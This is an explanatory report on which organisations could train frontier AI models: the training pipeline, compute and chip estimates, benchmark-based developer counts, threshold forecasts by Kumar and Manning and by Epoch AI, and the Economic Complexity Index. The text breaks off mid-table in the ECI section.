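# Which Actors Could Develop Frontier AI, and How Many Developers Governance Must Cover

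## What building a frontier model requires, and what it means to count the builders

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or close to the best capability available at a given date. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code and answer scientific questions, whereas older systems each did one job. A frontier developer is an organisation that has trained such a model itself, not one that rents, fine-tunes or resells someone else's. Because the definition depends on the date, a developer whose model first matches the previous spring's best scores in autumn 2026 is a follower, meaning that it reaches a capability some months after the frontier did.

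*Leading AI companies*, a tracker from the research institute Epoch AI, credits "a handful of companies and research labs" with the most powerful AI systems. Whether that number stays small depends on what building such systems requires, and the public evidence on this is uneven. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest systems. Most detailed accounts of training therefore come from developers somewhat behind the leaders, and these accounts probably understate what the leaders had to learn at larger scale.

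### From raw text to a running service

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides model development into stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean data. Much of it is public web text, so the skill lies in choosing what to keep. The Chinese developer DeepSeek assembled more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company filtered out templated and automatically generated pages, which can degrade a model trained on them. Intuition is a poor guide to choosing the mix. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, notes that scientific preprints can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training text. Hugging Face rates data curation as by far the strongest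 influence on a model's performance.

Pre-training comes next and usually takes most of the computing. The model predicts each next token in the data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (or weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so only the active parameters count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and saw 33 trillion tokens:

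6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary. This figure excludes post-training and failed attempts. Laws that set compute thresholds also measure compute in FLOP.

Failed attempts are common. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi published unusually full logs with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train by the same rule. Its loss, the measure of prediction error, repeatedly jumped with little warning. The team usually restarted from the latest saved copy, but in 40 cases it had to go further back. At one point the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18, and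 replays from the nearest copy kept failing within a few steps of the same place. Going back some 3,500 steps got the run past it. The trouble reappeared a little later, and the run resumed from a single saved copy more than forty times before a deeper rollback got it through. The team deliberately let its automatic monitor keep restarting the run like this, because repeated failure at one step is the signal for an engineer to step in and decide how far to rewind, a decision for which the report gives no formula.

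Rollbacks are not always enough. DeepSeek's engineers found that they only postponed the spikes in the V4 models. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. Letting the router work from a slightly older copy of the parameters helped, as did capping the extreme values, though the engineers concede that they do not fully understand why. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports an instability that had not appeared in the team's smaller models. Changing the routing did not fix it, and a different activation function fixed it but lowered benchmark scores, so the team settled on a penalty that keeps the experts' outputs from growing. Some of this knowledge is therefore available only to teams that have already trained at scale.

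As a counterexample, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated loss spike in an entire run. Its developers credit this stability to a monitoring system that logs signals from inside each expert. These models differ in architecture and settings, so the comparison cannot prove that monitoring made the difference. But if it did, the stable run also depended on know-how, which the team had built into its tools beforehand.

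Post-training turns the resulting base model into something useful. Developers fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist models this way, including ones for search and tool use, and merged their weights into one model. Good tasks with reliable checkers seem to be scarce. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces no new post-training algorithm and attributes essentially all of the release's gains to better synthetic data and practice environments. The methods still break, though. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a manual of lessons from reinforcement learning, lists five fixes and safeguards for one kind of router failure. It recommends one as the default, attaches caveats to two and marks the other two as not yet proven.

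Developers also need to evaluate their models throughout this process. When the K2 Team tested its merged model, it found that the model struggled with unfamiliar formats for agent tasks, so it added a final round of fine-tuning for them. Public benchmarks are of limited help because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, they often overstate practical usefulness. A developer therefore needs its own tests and people who can judge whether a higher score reflects a real improvement.

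The last step is serving, which means running the finished model for users. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model fill 758 gigabytes, so just holding them uncompressed takes six of the H200 chips the team trained it on. DeepSeek designed three schemes for storing intermediate results on disk, each balancing storage against repeated calculation differently. Reasoning models add to the cost of every query because they work through long intermediate steps before they answer.

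### Why one missing input can stop the whole

Economists call inputs complements when more of one is worth little without the others. The inputs to frontier training are strong complements. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pre-training on 504 chips, describes the problems that the developers of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, faced despite having 60 servers of new Nvidia chips. Compilation failed because a standard software tool did not yet support the version those chips needed. When the developers went from 16 servers to 60, measured throughput dropped by about a fifth until they reorganised how the machines shared the work. Competing requests for the same files made start-up take more than eight hours.

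Data faults can also look like machine faults. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes to stretches of text with almost no variety, such as one token repeated throughout. A team with good engineers but careless data preparation could spend days checking its machines for the cause of such a spike.

Complements do not have to come in fixed proportions, however, which affects any count of who could take part. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of data. Similar scores on some benchmarks are weak evidence of similar capability overall. Still, a developer short of one input can often make up part of the gap with another, unless it lacks that input entirely. The economic models of combined capabilities behind complexity indices start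 from this exception.

### What money can buy and what takes time

A newcomer can buy some version of nearly every input or get it for free, but that version rarely provides everything needed.

| Input | How a newcomer can get it | What it still has to build up |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Buy them, or rent time on someone else's | Practice in keeping thousands of chips working in step |
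| Training data | Download web text, license archives, generate synthetic text | Filters and a tested mix |
| Designs and training code | Download published ones | Judgement about which settings hold at larger scale |
| Finished weights | Download an open-weight model | The ability to train the next one |
| Experienced people | Hire them | Shared tools, routines and a memory of past failures |

Even strong teams commonly borrow from other developers. The K2 Team took the dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3. It also initially aimed for a batch size (the amount of text per training step) close to DeepSeek-V3's, then halved it after its own small trials. The most complete form of borrowing is downloading finished weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. Its developer may still withhold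 the training data and code, so the download may not include what is needed to build the model. K2-Horizon is an exception, since its team also released data, code, logs and 380 copies saved partway through training.

Some of the skills needed to train large models are now taught in courses. In August 2026, Sam Foreman of Argonne National Laboratory, an American government research centre, taught one called *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*. He set aside about 30 minutes for how to start a training run and about 60 for how to keep it going.

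How much still depends on experience that only time can supply is disputed, and Hugging Face provides evidence for both sides. Dozens of contributors spent a year on its first large project, BLOOM. Its training guide now estimates that two or three people with enough computing could pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3. But the same guide calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams that train every quarter pull ahead of those that train once a year, and Hugging Face's own experienced staff had to restart training a small model with 3 billion parameters after 1 trillion tokens. These claims are compatible because repeating a known recipe now takes few people, while frontier work depends on recipes that nobody has published yet. The estimate also covers only the main pre-training, and further work such as post-training needs more staff.

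### A supply chain that no country holds alone

AI chips come from a long international supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Stanford HAI's count, but does not manufacture them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia's rival AMD. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and firms such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States package and test the chips. Earlier in the chain, China produces much of the gallium and germanium that chipmaking needs, according to Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025).

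So no single country, including the United States and China, holds every input. A country's capacity to train frontier models can therefore depend on decisions made elsewhere, and an accident or a blockade in Taiwan would hit nearly all developers at once. This dependence does not by itself keep the number of developers small, because a foundry can supply many customers through the firms that design the chips.

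### Four meanings of "could"

The question of who could develop frontier AI has at least four answers, depending on what "could" means.

The narrowest count of developers includes only those that have already built a frontier model. Their identities are a matter of record, though secrecy about compute and methods leaves borderline cases open to dispute.

A wider count includes developers that follow the leaders. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. The lag may differ in other fields. Followers that rely on distillation, the training of a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's answers, may not be able to lead. Distillation requires a stronger model to exist already, so it cannot directly push the frontier forward.

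Potential developers have not trained a frontier model but could gather the inputs and know-how to do so within a stated time. The time limit is essential because a great many countries would qualify if they had twenty years to prepare. This group is the hardest to count because it requires judging know-how that has not yet been demonstrated. Cost narrows the group, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence from before December 2025.

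A final group of developers can only adapt models that others have built. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning all the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The main run covered at most 0.84 billion tokens (800 steps of 128 sequences, each up to 8,192 tokens), about 1/38,000 of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used in pre-training. The work is competent engineering, but it is not evidence that the team could have built the original model.

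Which developers to count depends on the purpose of the count. A regulator who wants inspectors inside every frontier developer can manage this while there are only a handful, but not if the rule also covers everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. Treaty negotiators have to consider potential developers. If the current leaders agree to slow down, an outsider two years behind becomes the most likely to overtake them, so the treaty needs either that outsider's signature or some control over the inputs the outsider lacks. Followers matter most to forecasters, because their lag determines how long only a few developers have a dangerous capability.

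The number of developers at the frontier could shrink while the number behind it grows. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That sum covers much besides training, but a new entrant would need money on roughly that scale to compete at the frontier. Meanwhile, distillation and distributed training have made it easier for poorer actors to build powerful systems.

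## Counting developers by training compute, chips and test scores

Public data from 2025 and 2026 support counts of leading AI developers ranging from two to about twenty. The number depends on whether the count is based on released models, chips or test scores, and on the cut-off used. There is no standard cut-off, so a count is hard to interpret unless its cut-off is given.

### Notable models by country and organisation

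Counting released models is the simplest approach. Epoch AI maintains a database of notable models, and Stanford HAI used a February 2026 copy to count the 2025 models by country. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Among organisations, OpenAI had the most models (19), followed by Google (12), Alibaba (11), Anthropic (7) and xAI (5). DeepSeek, South Korea's LG AI Research and China's Tsinghua University had 4 each. The list includes twenty organisations, five of which had a single model.

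"Notable" is a much lower bar than "frontier", however. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists the criteria, of which a model has to meet only one: more than 1,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a training cost above $1 million, state-of-the-art performance (usually on a recognised benchmark), or indisputable historical significance. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The low bar helps explain why the University of Illinois has three models on the 2025 list, as many as Meta.

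The database also doesn't cover every model. Epoch AI's staff choose the entries by hand and keep adding older models, so the totals for past years change between editions. A model whose authors work in two countries counts once for each country. A country's total can also come from only a few developers. LG probably accounts for four of the five models that put South Korea in third place.

A lower bar brings in many more models and makes the count less reliable. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* includes every known model above 10^23 FLOP, a level that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to reach, but warns that models kept secret may be missing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) shows how much the count at this level depends on which models are included. At least 324 models likely exceeded 10^23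 FLOP in May 2025, but only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate.

### Chips in use

Chip counts measure a developer's resources rather than its output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of five American developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

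| Developer | Capacity in December 2025, median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that some of these figures are much more certain than others. OpenAI disclosed that its computing drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch AI converted this power into a number of chips using the mix of processors Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million chips, which is close to the power-based estimate.

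The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a rival. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or an error in the memo could explain the gap. Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising and other products, and neither publishes the share that goes to its AI lab. Epoch AI assumes about half in each case and acknowledges that this involves guesswork. The order of the developers is therefore uncertain in places, especially between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

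The number five partly reflects which developers Epoch AI has researched. In *AI Chip Users* (2026), Epoch AI says it believes these five had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, but it attributes the American focus largely to the state of its own research. In principle, *AI Chip Users* would also include developers that compete at the frontier with fewer chips, such as the leading Chinese labs. A cut-off of 600,000 H100-equivalents gives five developers by the median estimates, but the number at a cut-off of 200,000 is unknown.

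The five developers appear to use a little over a third of the world's AI chips. Their median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and Stanford HAI puts global capacity at 17.1 million. The comparison is rough because developers cannot use chips that are still awaiting installation, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes elsewhere. The remaining 11 million H100-equivalents would be enough for almost eighteen more fleets the size of SpaceXAI's. Far fewer than eighteen new developers are likely, since owners would have to take many of those chips away from paying customers or profitable products, but the existing stock of chips does not by itself explain why there are so few developers.

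Money may explain more. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI puts its commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. Anthropic's reported spending rose from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion over the same period, and Epoch AI puts its bill for the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

These bills are higher than the cost of training one frontier model. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and about half to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that most of the research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer with few users could avoid much of the cost of serving users, but it could hardly avoid running experiments.

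### Test scores

Test scores measure results, so they give credit to developers that do well with fewer chips. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, combines a set of tests into an Intelligence Index. These are the best scores of seven developers when it launched version 4.3 of the index in September 2026:

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
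| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 42–47 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 42–47 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | 40 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 |

The ranges for Z.ai and Moonshot come from their places in the ranking, above a model that scored 42 and no higher than one that scored 47. With a cut-off at 50, there were two frontier developers, both American. There were three at 48 and at least six at 40, including three from China. Google and SpaceXAI are absent from the table; neither had a model at 48 or above, but either could raise the count at 40. Lowering the cut-off on this one index from 50 to 40 therefore at least triples the number of frontier developers and adds Chinese companies to an all-American group.

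A cut-off score also becomes outdated when the test changes. In July 2026, under an earlier version of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50, up from two in early June. One of the six was Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 had just come third with 57, three points behind the leader. By September, only two developers had a model above 50, because the newer version of the index was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, fell from 59 in July to 47 in September.

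The index has changed again since then. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which was in use by late November. This version has nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. To learn whether more developers have reached the frontier, researchers must therefore test old and new models on the same version. Otherwise, the count will mostly reflect how difficult the questions are.

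A different test can also produce a different set of leaders. For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis gives models 220 professional tasks, has a panel of judges compare the results in pairs, and converts the verdicts into a chess-style rating. In autumn 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro third at 1856. The margins of error were about 26 points either way, so the test could not reliably rank the three. OpenAI, joint first on the Intelligence Index in September, had no model in the top four. Part of the difference is timing, since Meta and Moonshot released these models in October. Release dates matter a great deal because new models arrive so quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that by mid-November its staff were already testing Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, successors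 to September's leaders.

One way to avoid the problem of changing scales is to set the cut-off in months behind the lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A six-month cut-off would include the developers of those open-weight models, while a three-month cut-off would exclude them.

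### Two forecasts of models above a compute threshold

Two forecasts from spring 2025 take opposite approaches to estimating how many models will pass the compute thresholds set in law.

Kumar and Manning start with the total. They had two estimates of how fast the compute for all AI work was growing: 6.3 times a year, from Epoch AI's database, and 3.4 times a year, from an earlier forecast of chip production and use. They trusted the second more and gave it three times the weight:

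(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They then assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work.

The next step fixes the size of the largest training run through what they call the largest model share, the fraction of a year's training compute that the biggest run takes. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. This share limits how many developers can train at the top. If the largest run takes 50% of all training compute, the other half can pay for just one more run of that size, so at most two developers can match it. If the largest run takes 5%, as many as twenty can. In general, for a largest model share s and one such run per developer:

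maximum number of developers at the largest scale = 1 / s

Kumar and Manning expected more developers to reach the largest scale, so from 2025 onward they let s vary between about 5% and 50% and gave more weight to low values.

Finally, Kumar and Manning divide the compute among models of different sizes. In the data up to 2023, each group of models received roughly ten times as much compute in total as the group of models one-tenth the size. About 90% of training compute therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% to models in the next band down. In 2023, the largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37% of the total of 1.35 × 10^26. They fill each band with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out. They repeat the procedure 1,000 times with different values for growth, s and the split between sizes, then count the models above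 each threshold.

Epoch AI instead starts with the largest training run, whose size it calculates by multiplying the cost of the biggest computing cluster by the computing power each dollar buys and by the length of the run. In its median scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 every year and requires a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Epoch AI then projects the number of notable models that will appear each year, which reaches 162 in 2030, and draws their sizes from the historical spread of model sizes relative to the largest run of their time. It adjusts that spread so that 11 of the 2030 models come within a factor of ten of the largest.

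Epoch AI also describes two scenarios it considers plausible extremes. In the conservative one, progress disappoints, the biggest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, and only three models a year come near the largest. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, the biggest cluster costs $1 trillion, and more than 50 models come near the largest in 2030. The first draft of the median scenario needed more electricity than Epoch AI thought the world could supply, so Epoch AI lowered the cost of the 2030 cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts for training alone, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

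For models above 10^26 FLOP, the cumulative totals compare as follows:

| Date | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median (conservative to aggressive scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | not stated |
| End of 2029 | not covered | 235 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning expect 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. The two forecasts agree fairly well until the start of 2027, then diverge. Their early agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both rely on Epoch AI's database and so miss whatever it misses.

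The few counts available so far fit the forecasts. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning cited 2 public models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25. Six of those 30 had appeared in the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by December, within their forecast range of 32 to 64. Epoch AI extrapolated 88 notable models for 2025, and Stanford HAI later counted 95, though Epoch AI's figure excludes models that only add post-training to an existing one.

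Kumar and Manning also ran their model on the years from 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count inside its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast. That seems too strong, because the data they used to fit the model, from 2017 to 2023, included the years they tested.

### Why a fixed threshold fills up and a relative one does not

Both forecasts use a fixed threshold, but Kumar and Manning also count models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Here the median stays between 14 and 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose the largest run of the year has size M and takes a share s of all training compute, and that compute is spread so that a group of models ten times larger gets exactly ten times as much. The number of new models between some threshold F and M is then approximately:

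N = ln(M / F) / s

For a relative threshold, F is always a tenth of M, so N = ln(10) / s, or about 2.3 / s. N therefore doesn't depend on the size of the largest run or on growth. If s is 16%, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale, N is between 14 and 15, almost exactly their median.

With a fixed threshold, F stays constant while M grows. If M grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, ln(M / F) rises by about 1.4 a year. If s stays the same, each year then adds about nine more new models than the year before. Kumar and Manning's medians follow this pattern closely, implying about 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years. The total therefore grows by more each year, but more slowly than exponentially.

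A steady count would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff. Kumar and Manning sketch a rule under which the regulator would look up the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model at least a tenth as large. But the count stays steady only if s, the largest run's share of all training compute, does too. If the largest run used half of all training compute, the formula would give about 5 models a year; at 5%, it would give 46. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. One developer that pulled far ahead could therefore push several others out of the count even though their models had not changed.

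A relative threshold also stops covering models that are still as capable as before. A run of 10^26 FLOP drops out once the largest run passes 10^27, even though better algorithms keep raising what 10^26 FLOP can achieve. Epoch AI cites estimates that each year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by between 1.8 and 5.3. After two years at those rates, a new run of 10^26 FLOP would match an older run of roughly 3 × 10^26 to 28 × 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold therefore tracks danger better if the danger depends on what a model can do, while a relative one is more suitable if it comes from capabilities that nobody has yet dealt with. The fixed threshold also produces a growing list. Kumar and Manning leave open which threshold to use.

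### From models to developers

Neither forecast estimates how many developers will produce these models, and Epoch AI names forecasting that number as a priority for future work. The number depends on how many large models each developer releases. Fifteen models a year within a factor of ten of the largest could come from fifteen developers with one model each, or from five with three each. The second case looks closer to recent practice, since OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42 of the notable models of 2025. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP could therefore rise while the number of developers stays constant or even falls.

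The number of models also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI's forecast treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because R1 is V3 with further training. A regulator that counted every deployed variant would have a longer list of models but the same developers. Kumar and Manning point out that rules may also reach companies that modify someone else's model, which would increase the number of regulated companies without adding any frontier developers.

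Secrecy affects each of these counts differently. Epoch AI found 70 notable base models released in 2023, but only 44 had a known figure for training compute. Its forecast extrapolates from models with known compute, which gives 61 models for 2025 instead of 88. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow by 2030, to 140 models instead of 155, and considers it small compared with the differences between its scenarios. That is reasonable for a total in the hundreds, but the gap matters more when counting the developers at the very top, where missing one or two can change the answer.

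Outsiders can often estimate training compute that a developer does not disclose. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. When it lacks the information for either method, it can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Because this last method infers compute from test scores, it cannot independently confirm a count of developers based on test scores. It will also overestimate compute if a developer has found a way to reach the same scores with less.

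Unreleased models are harder to correct for. Both forecasts cover only models that developers make public, and Artificial Analysis can only rank models it can test. Epoch AI thinks the public will probably know of the largest models at any given time and that most unknown models are small. This was a fair assumption while developers released their best models quickly. If a developer keeps a model for its own research, every count based on releases will rank that developer too low, perhaps for months.

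Chip estimates are less exposed to this problem, because a large cluster needs power, buildings and suppliers whether or not its owner releases anything. But the number of chips a developer has does not reveal whether it is training one enormous model, many modest ones or none. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

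## The Economic Complexity Index: inferring know-how from trade data

Model counts, chip counts and test scores cover only developers that already have something to measure. Counting potential developers requires inferring their know-how from other things they do. Economists have worked on a similar problem since 2009, using export records to infer the know-how of countries.

César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced the method in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009), which compares capabilities to Lego pieces. If a child has built a Lego car, we can infer that the child has wheels without looking in the box. Likewise, a country that exports jet engines must have the engineers, suppliers and institutions needed to make them. Researchers can use the method without a list of these capabilities, which makes it attractive for frontier AI, where much of the know-how is unwritten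 and no complete list exists.

The best-known measure based on this idea is the Economic Complexity Index (ECI), which is unrelated to the Epoch Capabilities Index for AI models.

### From export shares to a score

The calculation starts with a table in which X_cp is the value of product p that country c exports. Large countries export more of almost everything, so the first step removes the effect of size. A country's revealed comparative advantage (RCA) in a product is the product's share of the country's exports, divided by its share of world exports:

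RCA_cp = (X_cp / X_c) / (X_p / X)

Here X_c is the country's total exports, X_p is world exports of the product, and X is all world exports. If machine tools make up 3% of a country's exports and 1% of the world's, the country's RCA in machine tools is 3. The second step converts the RCA into a binary value, M_cp, which is 1 if the RCA is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

Adding up the ones for a country gives its diversity, M_c, which is the number of products it specialises in. Adding them up for a product gives its ubiquity, M_p, which is the number of countries that specialise in it. Ubiquity alone is a poor guide to how hard a product is to make, because a product can also be rare when few countries have the ore it requires.

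OEC's *Methods*, a guide from the trade-data website Observatory of Economic Complexity, compares the problem to grading an exam without knowing which questions are hard. A question that only strong students answer correctly is probably hard, and a student who answers hard questions is probably strong. The ECI applies this circular reasoning through averages. A country's score is the average complexity of its products, and a product's score, the Product Complexity Index (PCI), is the average complexity of the countries that specialise in it:

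ECI_c = (1 / M_c) × sum over p of (M_cp × PCI_p)

PCI_p = (1 / M_p) × sum over c of (M_cp × ECI_c)

Putting the second equation into the first leaves only countries, connected by a table of weights W:

W_cc' = (1 / M_c) × sum over p of (M_cp × M_c'p / M_p)

W replaces each country's score with a weighted average of all the scores, giving the most weight to countries with similar exports. Repeated often enough, this gives every country the same score. An eigenvector of W is a set of scores that keeps its proportions when W is applied. In the first eigenvector all the scores are equal, so it can't distinguish between countries. The ECI is the second eigenvector, the pattern of differences between countries that fades most slowly as the averaging is repeated. Researchers then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so most scores fall between −2 and 2.

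For example, suppose country A makes goods 1 to 4, B makes goods 1 to 3, C makes goods 1 and 2, and D makes only good 1. The second eigenvector is (1, 0, −1, −2). We can check this for D by multiplying by W. All four countries make D's only good, so D's row of W gives each country a weight of 1/4. D's new score is (1 + 0 − 1 − 2) / 4 = −0.5, a quarter of its old score. The other three scores are also multiplied by 1/4, so the proportions stay the same. After standardising, the ECI is 1.34 for A, 0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.34 for D.

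The example records which goods each country makes. With real RCA values, A could not specialise in every good, because an above-average share in some goods means a below-average share in others. The scores are also relative, so A's score would change if D learned to make good 4, even if A still made the same goods.

### How close a country is to a new product

The ECI gives each country one number, which does not show what the country might make next. For this, economists use relatedness, which starts from the proximity between two products:

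proximity(p, p') = (number of countries specialised in both) / max(M_p, M_p')

Dividing by the larger ubiquity gives the smaller of two conditional probabilities. In the example, every country that makes good 4 also makes good 1, but only one of the four countries that make good 1 also makes good 4, so the proximity is 0.25, not 1. Without this rule, a rare product would look close to any product that every country makes.

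Relatedness density is the share of the nearby products that a country already has, weighted by proximity:

density(c, p) = [sum over p' of M_cp' × proximity(p, p')] / [sum over p' of proximity(p, p')]

For good 4, leaving good 4 itself out of both sums, the densities are:

| Country | Good 1 (proximity 0.25) | Good 2 (proximity 0.33) | Good 3 (proximity 0.50) | Density for good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
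| B | yes | yes | yes | 1.08 / 1.08 = 1.0 |
| C | yes | yes | no | 0.58 / 1.08 = 0.54 |
| D | yes | no | no | 0.25 / 1.08 = 0.23 |

B is the most likely next maker of good 4, though a density of 1.0 does not mean a probability of 100%. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (Juhász, Wachs and colleagues, 2024) applied these formulas to kinds of open-source software instead of exported goods. Of 764 cases in which a country did not specialise in a kind of software in 2020 and 2021, only 42 led to a lasting specialisation by 2022 and 2023. The chance of gaining one was about 12–13% when density was one standard deviation above average, compared with a base rate of 5–6%.

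Density therefore roughly doubles the odds of entry, but alone it explains only about 1% of the variation in who enters. Juhász and colleagues point out that entry is rare and that other relatedness studies report similarly low figures. Even so, a list of potential AI developers based on density would include many countries that never become developers.

### The capability model

For a long time, the connection between hidden capabilities and these formulas was mostly a metaphor. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) objects that researchers almost universally cite this metaphor as the foundation of economic complexity, even though it does not fully explain the mathematics. The paper does accept that a simple recipe model reproduces the main pattern in trade, which is that most countries export simple products and only a few export complex ones. In this model, a country makes a product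 only if it has every ingredient.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, tried to close this gap by deriving the ECI from a model of production. In their model, country c has capability b with probability r_cb, and product p requires it with probability q_pb. Production fails if the product requires a capability that the country lacks, which has probability q_pb × (1 − r_cb). Output is therefore a constant A multiplied by the probability that this never happens:

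Y_cp = A × product over b of [1 − q_pb × (1 − r_cb)]

The case with one capability, two countries and two goods already shows what the RCA step does (with A set to 1):

| Country | Simple good (q = 0.2) | Demanding good (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
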